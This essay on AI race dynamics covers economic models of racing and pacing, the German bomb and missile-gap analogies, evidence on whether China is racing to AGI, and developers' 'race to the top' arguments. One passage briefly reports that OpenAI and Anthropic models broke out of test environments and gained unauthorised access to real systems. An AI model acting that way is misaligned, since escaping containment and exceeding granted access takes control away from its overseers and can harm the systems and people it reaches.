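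The prospect of a large disaster can therefore deter a developer only if holding back would make the disaster less likely. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a case in which it would. In the model, two firms continually adjust their speed and observe each other while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. The risk depends on how far the more capable firm has moved beyond what that knowledge can handle, so a leader that pauses lowers the risk for both firms, even if the other keeps working to catch up.

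When the risk is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels, both racing and pacing are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. At high levels, only pacing is stable. Faster safety progress and more patient firms also favour pacing. The model can thus produce something like Tan's race or something like RAND's restraint. It has no finish line, and the firms earn profits continuously as their capabilities grow, so they can race forever without either expecting AGI on any particular date.

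Firms can also have a reason to let a rival release first. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), two firms decide whether to release an AI product now or test it first and perhaps release it later. An early release wins a larger market share, which can lead both firms to release too soon. But an early release also shows the other firm whether such products are safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe product. As the products become more likely to be unsafe, the firms move from releasing too early to waiting for each other, and at very high probabilities neither releases early. Tan's players can't benefit from waiting this way, because one failed deployment ruins both.

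### What a nearer date changes

Preemption depends on the order in which developers finish, so a forecast that moves everyone's arrival forward equally may not strengthen it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories that each choose how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers the period from the automated coder to an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The laboratories' chances of winning a commercial prize depend only on the gaps between their arrival dates, so those chances would not change if all three arrived a month earlier. A one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5.

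Gan also separates the reasons for haste. In the model's main scenario, each month of delay reduces the total risk of catastrophe by giving safety research more time. If one rule bound all three laboratories, a 0.25% reduction in risk would be enough to compensate them for receiving the money later. A laboratory that is racing accepts another month's delay only if it reduces the risk by at least 8.3%. Half a percentage point of the difference arises because the laboratory counts only its own third of the harm it may cause, and the other 7.5 points come from its wish to get ahead.

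The racing laboratories finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months, with a 6% chance. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the contest so that the racing laboratories would finish in that time. This partly builds in a large role for the contest. The contest accounts for about 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk when Gan averages two ways of calculating its share, and 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Two racing laboratories take about 28 months to finish, and four take less than 15.

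In Gan's model, laboratories would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their findings immediately, because none could get ahead. They therefore hurry mainly because they want a lead, and that motive doesn't depend on the year in which the race takes place. But they race even faster if the period is shorter than about 13 months and the contest is otherwise the same.

A nearer date can also raise the value of the final prize relative to what developers earn along the way. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with a set number of rounds. The fastest player collects a small benefit in each round, and the first to complete them all wins a much larger prize. A player that ignores safety saves money and moves 1.5 times as fast, but risks a setback that wipes out its gains. The simulated players tend to copy whichever strategy has earned the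 most.

In one version, the prize is worth 10,000 and each round's benefit is worth 4. If the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, far more than the benefit. If it lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so a player gains more by collecting the small benefits safely than by hurrying. When constant unsafe play carried a 60% risk of a setback, unsafe players took over in short races and safe players took over in long ones. In a short race, the players would be better off if they all played safe once that risk exceeded 33%, but safe play spread only when it exceeded 78%, so between those values they rushed even though it left them worse off.

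The simulation is good evidence that a short race can be more dangerous than a long one, but weaker evidence that a forecast can make a race more dangerous. The simulated players copy what has worked and never plan ahead, so their behavior depends on how long the race actually is. A real developer does plan ahead, and might act as if the race were short merely because it believed so.

RAND's report also has a version with repeated rounds, and in that one the players look ahead. In every round there is a probability *p* that AGI does not arrive, in which case both countries earn some income from ordinary AI and choose again. Let *G* be the extra income per round that a country gets by keeping to the baseline pace instead of accelerating while its rival is cautious. If each country must stick to one pace throughout, restraint is stable when

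((1 − *p*) / *p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *G*.

The square brackets contain the net gain from accelerating in the original game. The fraction in front of them grows as AGI gets closer. Suppose the net gain is 10 and caution brings in 2 more per round. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the left side is about 1.1 and restraint is stable. If the chance is 50%, the left side is 10 and both countries accelerate. They switch from restraint to acceleration at a chance of one in six, so here a belief that AGI is near is enough to start a race.

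Other values reverse the result. Suppose the shared harm is large enough that accelerating brings a country a net loss of 10 when AGI arrives, but gains it 2 more in each round before then. Restraint is now stable only if the chance of AGI arriving in a given round exceeds one in six. While AGI is far off, the countries accelerate for the gain in each round. As it approaches, they have reason to slow down, because a nearer date gives more weight to everything AGI will bring, including a disaster.

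Which case fits an AI company depends on whether hurrying earns it money before AGI arrives. It probably does for a company that sells its models, because customers want the best one available. If having hurried would also benefit such a company once AGI arrives, it will hurry however far away AGI is forecast to be. A forecast matters more to a company that has to give up present income to hurry.

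RAND's model can't represent the whole feedback loop because the probability that AGI arrives in a given round is fixed. In the model, accelerating improves a country's chance of being first but doesn't bring AGI any sooner.

### What a rival's success reveals

Developers don't know how hard AGI is to build, but they learn something about it from each other's progress. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, models a research race in which firms are unsure how quickly the work can succeed. When a rival completes an intermediate stage, a firm falls further behind and is less likely to win. But the rival's success also suggests that the project is easier than the firm had feared, an effect Choi sums up as "If you can do that, why not me?" The firm may put in more or less effort, depending on which effect is larger.

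Suppose a developer thinks the next stage is equally likely to be easy, with a 40% chance of success in any year, or hard, with a 5% chance. A rival then completes it within a year. The rival's success is eight times as likely if the stage is easy, so the developer's confidence that it is easy should rise from 50% to 89%. The developer's estimate of its own chance of success in the following year then rises from 22.5% to 36%. If the developer was about to abandon the project as hopeless, the rival's success could persuade it to continue.

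Failure has the opposite effect. In Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), *Dynamic Research-and-Development Competition with Learning*, firms that keep working without success become more pessimistic, spend less and may leave the race. In the example, a year of failure should lower the developer's confidence that the stage is easy from 50% to 39%. If a rival also fails that year, the developer's confidence should fall to 29%. Malueg and Tsutsui found that, for a given level of optimism, each firm tends to invest more when it has more competitors. But the number of firms affects how fast they learn, so a larger field does not always invest more as time goes on.

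These two models most closely match how AI timelines affect a race. One company's breakthrough can shorten the timelines of all its rivals, and those rivals may then spend more and produce the next breakthrough. The shortening of timelines after a breakthrough fits the alternative explanation, and the feedback loop begins only when rivals respond by spending more. The loop can also run in reverse, because a few disappointing years would lengthen timelines and give companies reason to cut their research.

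### When a laggard speeds up and when it gives up

A developer six months behind the leader can catch up by working 10% faster than the leader if the leader will finish in five years. If the leader will finish in one year, the developer has to work 50% faster. With three months left, it has to work three times as fast. A nearer finish makes a given gap harder to close, though the developer also has to sustain the extra effort for less time. It has reason to speed up if it can work that fast for a short time and would lose heavily by coming second. If it can't, or if second place is still valuable, it does better to save its money.

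Dropping safety work may be the quickest way to speed up. Tan considers what happens when players can monitor each other's progress. If the leader sees that its rival won't be able to deploy AGI for a long time, it can stop worrying about preemption and wait until deployment is worth the risk. If the laggard sees that the leader is about to deploy, it may release an unsafe system first because it expects to lose everything otherwise. Monitoring could therefore reduce the pressure to hurry early in a race but increase it near the end. Tan suggests combining monitoring with prize-sharing, so that the laggard has something to gain by holding back.

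This sprint depends on how close the leader is to finishing. If the expected arrival of AGI moves from 2035 to 2030 but the leader is still far from deployment, Tan's laggard has no new reason to rush. It would have a reason if it learned that the leader was weeks from deployment, even if its forecast for the industry had not changed.

Armstrong and colleagues show why a laggard might accept defeat. When every team's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity (how much a team hates losing to its rival), up to a maximum of 1. At that level, the second team could win only by dropping so many precautions that it would expect no more from winning than from letting the leader win. With a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.6 if enmity is 0.5 but only 0.3 if enmity is 1, because a laggard that hates losing more will take more risk to win.

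In many older models of R&D races, a firm's chance of a discovery depends only on its current work, so its past work has no effect on its behaviour. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, lets firms build up knowledge and finds that, under some conditions, a firm that has fallen behind works to catch up. Knowledge accumulation is a more realistic assumption for AI developers, who keep much of what they learn. States may behave similarly. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a moratorium between a leading state and a lagging one, and in one case the leader prefers to pause while the laggard still prefers to race.

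Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they fall behind. In Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a participant one step forward. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward, but raised the risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

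Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Participants chose no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, with roughly 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds in the fullest analyses. Those behind also chose it more often than those ahead.

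The finding about opponents is the better supported of the two. In the full analyses, the effect of race position varied with the participant's own previous choice. After both players had chosen safely, being further ahead made an unsafe choice less likely, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions. Another experiment would need to confirm these patterns, because the researchers found them after their planned tests had failed. It would also need a finish that participants could see approaching. In this experiment, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round after the fifth, so the expected end never got closer as participants kept playing.

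## How developers and governments misjudge their rivals

Developers and governments have to infer what their rivals want from what they can see, such as data centres, hiring and speeches, although most models of a race assume that they already know. These are poor clues, because a country that hopes to dominate others and a country that only fears domination may build the same things. Rivals may mistake each other's precautions for attempts to win and respond by building more, which strengthens each side's suspicions. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, and Rendall and colleagues warn that AGI could create an intense one.

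Suppose American officials think there is a 20% chance that China is racing to AGI, and then learn of a huge new Chinese data centre. A racing China would certainly build it. If there is a 60% chance that a China interested only in ordinary commerce would build it too, the news should raise the officials' estimate to 29%. If they wrongly put that chance at only 10%, their estimate will jump to 71%. If they then announce a crash programme, Chinese officials will have much better evidence that the United States is racing. Officials can also take heavy spending as a sign that a country is ahead, when it may be spending heavily because it is behind.

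Companies know more about their rivals than governments do about theirs, since they sell competing products and hire each other's staff, but they can't see each other's unreleased models. They may also overestimate what a lead is worth. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". In late 2025 four companies overtook one another within a month. That doesn't refute a prediction about later models, but the prediction gave any company that believed it a reason to treat any rival's release as possibly decisive.

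### The German bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The fear was reasonable, as Germany had some of the world's best physicists. But in 1942, the year the United States set up the Manhattan Project, the German authorities decided against a full-scale effort. Nearly all the work on the American project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion, took place after that decision.

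In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near building an atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the American bomb project because of the German threat, and he left that December. No other scientist is known to have left because that threat had gone. The finding was secret, and most of the workforce didn't know what they were building, but the scientists knew that Germany had surrendered in May 1945, and they went on to test the first bomb in July. Rotblat later recalled that some colleagues wanted to see whether it would work, and that others hoped it would end the war with Japan or worried about their careers.

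A mistaken belief about a rival can therefore start a project that continues after people discover the mistake, because by then they have other reasons to finish it. The belief can also create a real rival. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whose comment appears in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), points out that once the United States had the bomb, other countries were bound to want one. Stalin greatly expanded a small Soviet project in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

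The comparison with AI is weak in two respects. First, Germany worked in secret, whereas Chinese developers publish research and release models that anyone can test. American officials know that China builds advanced AI, so their mistake, if they are making one, is about its purpose. Second, the United States was at war with Germany, or about to be, when it made the main decisions. Wrongly assuming that Germany had no bomb could have lost the war, which justified acting on thin evidence.

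### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik that October. A year after the test, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. Many politicians took this estimate of Soviet industrial capacity as a forecast of actual production. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged them by boasting of mass production. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960 and won.

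In September 1961, after satellite photographs gave them a better view, analysts cut their estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in his Obsolete article, gives the true number as four, while the United States had dozens. By his count, the 1958 figure of 500 was 125 times too high.

The correction didn't end the American build-up, which reached 1,054 missiles in 1967. The Soviet Union built faster in the later 1960s and had about 1,500 by 1972, so the gap that Kennedy had warned of eventually appeared. The Soviet build-up was partly a response to American missiles, but Soviet leaders also wanted to avoid another humiliation like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. That crisis had itself arisen partly because Khrushchev was trying to make up for having so few long-range missiles.

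Satellites could settle the argument over the missile gap because missile sites are large and easy to count. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise. A mistaken belief about China's AI programme could therefore last longer than the belief in a missile gap did.

The columnist Marc Thiessen sees a different weakness in the comparison. Thiessen (2026), *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, who argues that the United States could always have caught up in missiles by producing them faster. But if AI builds better AI, a country that falls behind may never catch up. Underestimating China would then be more dangerous than underestimating the Soviet Union was, and officials would be right to act on weaker evidence. Self-improving AI would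 also make overestimating China more dangerous, however, because an unnecessary race would push developers to hurry through the stage at which a mistake is hardest to reverse.

### Did the race with China begin as a fiction?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, argues that the strong version of the race story "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". In that version, the United States and China are both trying to reach AGI first, and the winner will use AI to improve AI until its lead becomes permanent. As Amadori and colleagues quote him, he accepts that a permanent lead may become possible, but objects that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He thinks the competitors in the race to AGI are mostly American companies.

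In a 2025 article for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, found that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods would probably not reach it. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority. They wanted businesses to adopt AI so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports. Chinese companies were also giving away some of their best models, which would make little sense in a contest for permanent dominance.

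Later policy documents mostly fit this account. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) reports that China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. China's March 2026 five-year plan says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but the usual Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so officials who use it may mean something less dramatic. The government had also made no concerted move to take central control of the country's computing power, which a state-led attempt at AGI would probably require.

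Much of this case comes from a small group of researchers. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the paper that Transformer based its article on, and Rendall and colleagues rely heavily on his work, so the agreement among these sources is weaker confirmation than it looks. However, anyone can check the policy documents.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", an influential claim that Lovely criticizes. Lovely searched the commission's 793-page report and found only a handful of references to AGI, all in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. None supported Helberg's claim. The report also contained basic errors, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed.

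Hawks often cite China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Lovely notes that the plan aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, which suggests an ambition for ordinary industrial growth. A country that expected AGI to transform its economy would have set a much higher target. Lovely didn't claim to know that China wasn't racing to build AGI. The commission gave no evidence that it was, but such evidence may still have existed, and Lovely wrote before the Chinese company DeepSeek released the models that alarmed Washington in early 2025.

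### Who gains from the story

Something other than evidence must explain why a claim with so little support has succeeded. Rendall and colleagues point to the political scientist Jack Snyder, whose *Myths of Empire* (1991) asked why great powers so often pursue expansion and arms build-ups that leave them surrounded by enemies. Snyder argued that small, well-organised groups benefit from these policies while the whole country bears the burden. No group is strong enough to get its way alone, so they support each other's demands. In Germany before 1914, industrialists and the navy wanted a fleet, which antagonised Britain, and landowners wanted tariffs on imported grain, which antagonised Russia. To win support for such policies, these groups exaggerate foreign threats, and outsiders struggle to contradict them because the groups control much of the information. Eventually some leaders believe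 the exaggerations themselves.

Some AI companies appeal to the contest with China to support incompatible policies. According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the Trump administration's AI plan and cited it in support of every request, including faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules. Anthropic cites China as a reason to restrict chip exports, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

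In 2017, before the present AI boom, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim about China was "just being used as a sales pitch".

Snyder thought democracies were less prone to such myths, because the voters who pay for a policy can object to it. People who profit from a warning may still be right, but the companies' interests are a reason to check what they say about China against other evidence.

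### What China is doing

Researchers at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, find that China is pursuing both AGI and practical uses of AI, and reject the idea that it has chosen practical uses instead. They find that the state supports several routes to AGI, including large language models like those of American companies, designs inspired by the brain, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. An analyst who looked only for enormous language models would miss much of this work. Still, a country can want AGI without trying to get there first, and a broad research programme with no deadline is what one would expect from a country that thinks AGI is some way off.

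Chinese companies have stated their aims more boldly than the government has. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief called it the company's primary objective. Their budgets are much smaller than their American rivals'. Transformer reports that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock-market listing, while Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Amadori and colleagues cite a Chinese announcement of 1 trillion yuan, or about $140 billion, for AI and robotics. The four largest American investors plan to spend about five times as much in 2026 alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts America's total computing power at about ten times China's.

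However, low spending by Chinese companies is ambiguous evidence of whether China wants to race, because a country that wanted to race but lacked the means would also spend little. American export controls limit the advanced chips these companies can buy, which may be why they spend less. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for laboratories with fewer chips and less capital.

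Chinese models have nevertheless come close to American ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites figures showing that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in the thirteen months to early 2025. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe DeepSeek's V3, released in late 2024, as matching the performance of leading Western models. Both comparisons are more than a year old and leave out unreleased systems, so the gap between the two countries' best models could now be quite different.

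A short gap between China and the leader is weak evidence that China is trying to win, because following is cheaper than leading. Elgan (2026), in *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*, lists some of the ways to follow, including hiring, theft and "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. In his comment on Lovely's article, Gwern relays the impressions of Steve Hsu, a physicist who had been talking to Chinese officials, investors and researchers. Hsu found no interest in an arms race, but he did find a "quiet confidence" that China could catch up a few years after any breakthrough and make more money from it. A country with that strategy would stay close behind the leader and get AGI sooner if the leader sped up.

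Some arguments for staying ahead of China don't depend on its intentions. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model, Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official quoted in NonZero Newsletter, wrote that the consequences of losing the AI arms race were "no longer theoretical". He was thinking of cyberattacks. A Chinese model that could break into American networks would be dangerous even if its makers had never thought about AGI.

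The American government's position is inconsistent. Elgan quotes Donald Trump saying in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, saying that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead. But in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, Bessent describes China as "trailing substantially". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, when he was the White House's AI czar, defined winning as getting the world to run on American technology. The administration has also repeatedly loosened controls on chip exports to China, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that Washington isn't consistently racing either. When officials talk about an "AI race", they may mean a contest for customers or for military advantage, and listeners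 in Beijing can't easily tell which.

### Has the belief come true?

Belief in a race to AGI helped make the contest over chips real. The Biden administration imposed broad export controls in October 2022 partly because it believed that whichever country reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. The controls gave China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American restrictions provoke Chinese retaliation, which leads to harsher restrictions. This pattern is close to that of the missile build-up, although China had wanted to make its own chips long before 2022.

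There is less evidence that the Chinese government has started racing to AGI. Chinese AI leaders have been warned to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal confidential information. This is a small step towards the secrecy that Rendall and colleagues associate with the nuclear arms race but had not yet seen in AI. The 2026 plan's reference to general AI could be another step, but it commits the government to very little.

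American talk of a race may already have weakened the case for caution in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for an AI conference when the White House published its AI plan in July 2025. The plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is a single anecdote, and there has also been pressure to take safety seriously. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) observed in December that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue.

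If the Chinese government began to race, it would probably concentrate scarce chips in one or a few laboratories and fund training runs that customers would not pay for. It might also set a date for AGI and stop companies from releasing their best models. Several of these changes together would be much better evidence of a race than one alone, because each could have another cause. For example, a company might stop giving away models because it wants to make more money from them.

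The loosened export controls are a partial test of whether the Chinese government wants to race to AGI. If Chinese companies can buy more advanced chips and the government directs most of them to a few frontier laboratories, a chip shortage was probably holding back a race. If the chips go mainly to ordinary businesses, or the government discourages purchases to protect Chinese chipmakers, AGI is probably not its first priority.

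Even clear evidence that China is racing to build AGI wouldn't show that American beliefs were the cause. The success of ChatGPT and its successors could by itself have persuaded Chinese leaders to pursue AGI, as it persuaded many American leaders. The case that American beliefs were self-fulfilling would be stronger if Chinese officials cited American plans as their reason for racing, and if changes in Chinese policy followed American announcements more closely than advances in AI. A public American Manhattan Project for AGI would probably produce both kinds of evidence.

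## The argument that careful developers must keep up

Distrust of rivals can turn a concern for safety into a reason to race. In May 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he went on, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from public records, contains much of an argument that leading developers still make:

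1. AGI is coming soon, whatever we do.
2. Whoever leads its development will shape how it turns out.
3. We are more careful than our rivals.
4. So we should stay at the front.

The argument is urgent because it assumes AGI will come soon. A company that expected AGI in 2060 could accept the rest of the argument and still spend ten years on safety research before trying to catch up.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a version of this argument. Anthropic warns that if one developer paused to improve its safety measures while others carried on without strong ones, the world could end up less safe. The least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

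Some people who work for these companies think only this argument could justify their work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its models, although he put the chance that the technology being built would destroy humanity's future at 10% or more. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he writes that the only viable reason to try to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is that someone else may build it otherwise. He also gives a bad version of that reason, that others will build it anyway "and I want to be part of the action".

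### Is it coming whatever one company does?

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two colleagues argued that stopping superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". They said that the benefits are enormous, the cost of building it falls every year, and the number of developers is growing fast, so stopping them all would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei called the transition to powerful AI "inevitable" and thought powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further.

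These are reasons to doubt that anyone can prevent AGI forever, but they don't show that a leading developer has no effect on when it arrives. Two of OpenAI's reasons, falling costs and the growing number of developers, result partly from what leading developers do.

The effects of several companies can add up. Suppose AGI would arrive in January 2032 without the five leading developers, and each of them brings it forward by three months. The head of each company can truthfully say that closing the company would delay AGI by only three months, and may call that negligible. But together the five bring AGI forward by 15 months, to October 2030.

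The developers' separate effects may not add up to their combined effect. If one developer closed, the others might hire its staff and rent its chips, and AGI would arrive almost on schedule. Each of the five could then estimate its own effect as nearly zero, even if all five together had moved the date by years. A developer can also have a larger effect than its own research suggests, because its progress makes its rivals hurry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this point about countries. They argue that racing might be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but that a country can influence whether its opponent races.

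Carlsmith replies that some developers say they will press ahead whatever anyone else does, so a company that held back could not expect all the others to follow. He is probably right, and the sum doesn't prove that any one of the five should close. But it does give them a strong reason to slow down together, which Carlsmith also supports. The physicist Max Tegmark, a prominent campaigner for AI regulation, thinks the companies missed a chance to do so. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), he blames them for creating the race and argues that it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary safety commitments into law.

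### What a leader can shape

A lead is only useful if it lasts. In the 2023 Astral Codex Ten blog post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander describes how earlier leads had disappeared. DeepMind was ahead until OpenAI caught up. Within months of OpenAI's advances in language models, at least Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones, and small start-ups soon matched OpenAI's image generator. Alexander concluded that the research had "just moved everyone forward together". The quick succession of leaders in late 2025 fits the same pattern.

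The leader must also be willing to give up its lead at the right moment. Alexander reconstructs the reasoning by supposing that the careful developers are two years ahead. If they pause now, safety researchers get two more years to study weak systems. If they wait until just before dangerous systems appear, researchers can spend those two years on systems much closer to the dangerous ones. The careful developers should therefore go at full speed now and stop later. But this plan fails if the lead has shrunk to two months by then, or if the company would rather use the lead to sell a better product. Anthropic promises in its policy to delay a sufficiently capable model if it is clearly ahead and can't yet make a strong case that the model is safe, but only while it believes its lead is significant.

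There is some tension between believing that a company hardly affects when AGI arrives and believing that it strongly affects how AGI turns out. Both can be true, since a safety technique might spread to the whole industry without speeding it up. But much of a leading company's influence comes from having the best models, and building those models also pushes the field forward.

A company close behind the leader can still have some kinds of influence, because it can study advanced models, publish safety research and advise governments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the first developer of AGI could completely dominate everyone else. If they are right, coming second is less dangerous than the argument implies, and a careful company could stay slightly behind the leader without giving up much.

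### Everyone thinks they are the careful one

In 2015 Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AI first. A year later, according to an email quoted by Tom's Hardware, Musk worried that Demis Hassabis of Google's DeepMind "could create an AGI dictatorship". In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, feared that not building AI would leave it to authoritarian governments. Each developer can make the same argument with a different rival in mind.

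If each of five developers believes it is the most careful, at least four are wrong. An outsider who knew nothing else about them would give each a one-in-five chance of being right. A developer that cites its own carefulness as a reason to keep up therefore needs evidence that its rivals couldn't also produce.

People judge their own motives poorly, especially when they profit from the flattering answer. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026), Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI for decades, argues that people build self-images full of comforting lies about how well they balance their own interests with everyone else's. He sees the same mixture of sincere worry and self-interest in Amodei, in the rivalry between the United States and China, and to some extent in himself. He rejects the idea that safety depends on getting AGI into the right hands.

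Testimony from inside the companies is mixed. Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. In his view, both companies care more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). Carlsmith, by contrast, felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than he would have joining some of its competitors, because he thought its attitude to safety was better.

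The companies' records are also inconclusive. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, described the incidents at other companies, including Anthropic, as less severe than OpenAI's. He may well be right, but as Anthropic's chief executive he is not a neutral judge.

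A company can also become less careful because of the race it joined. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, and it gave other developers' behaviour as its main reason for rewriting the policy in February 2026. Even the most careful developer may not be careful enough. Carlsmith thinks no company, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

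### The race to the top

Amodei defends Anthropic's position with what he calls the "race to the top". He explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the aim is to make other developers safer, not to build safe AI before they can build unsafe AI. A leading company adopts a good practice and shows that it can still compete, and its rivals then copy the practice to avoid losing staff, customers or public respect.

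Amodei's main example is hiring. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down which practice made the difference. He writes that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can also adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

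There is some evidence for this. Anthropic's first scaling policy, in 2023, set out the safeguards it would need as its models improved. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, Anthropic (2026) reported. Some companies also introduced filters to block help with biological weapons, and California, New York and the European Union began to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. But Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, points out that similar frameworks don't prove that Anthropic caused the change, because all the companies faced the same pressure from regulators. Axios reported that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company stood up to the Pentagon. This shows that a stand on principle can be popular with customers, but not that it changed what rivals did.

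Practices probably spread by example more easily when they cost a developer little. Anthropic said it had introduced its existing safeguards on its own at reasonable cost, but that stricter ones might be impossible without collective action. It had also hoped that other companies and governments would be persuaded to act when a model reached a dangerous level of capability, but it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had reached that level. Carlsmith is wary of counting on Anthropic to do good when doing so would seriously damage its business. Slowing down is among the most expensive practices a developer could adopt, so it is among the least likely to spread by example.

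Amodei writes that the race to the top works best for the leading company, but he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that its record supports the overall strategy. He doesn't estimate how much sooner AGI will arrive because of Anthropic. But once a company accepts that it speeds up the field, it can no longer treat AGI's arrival date as fixed, and it has to show that the good it does outweighs the loss of time before AGI.

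### Using up spare computing power

OpenAI once gave a reason to hurry that would apply even without careless rivals. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), Altman argued that a gradual transition to AGI would give people and institutions time to adapt. He thought shorter timelines would probably make the transition more gradual "due to less of a compute overhang" (quoted in Lovely, *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*). A compute overhang is spare computing power that developers could quickly use to make AI much more capable once they knew how.

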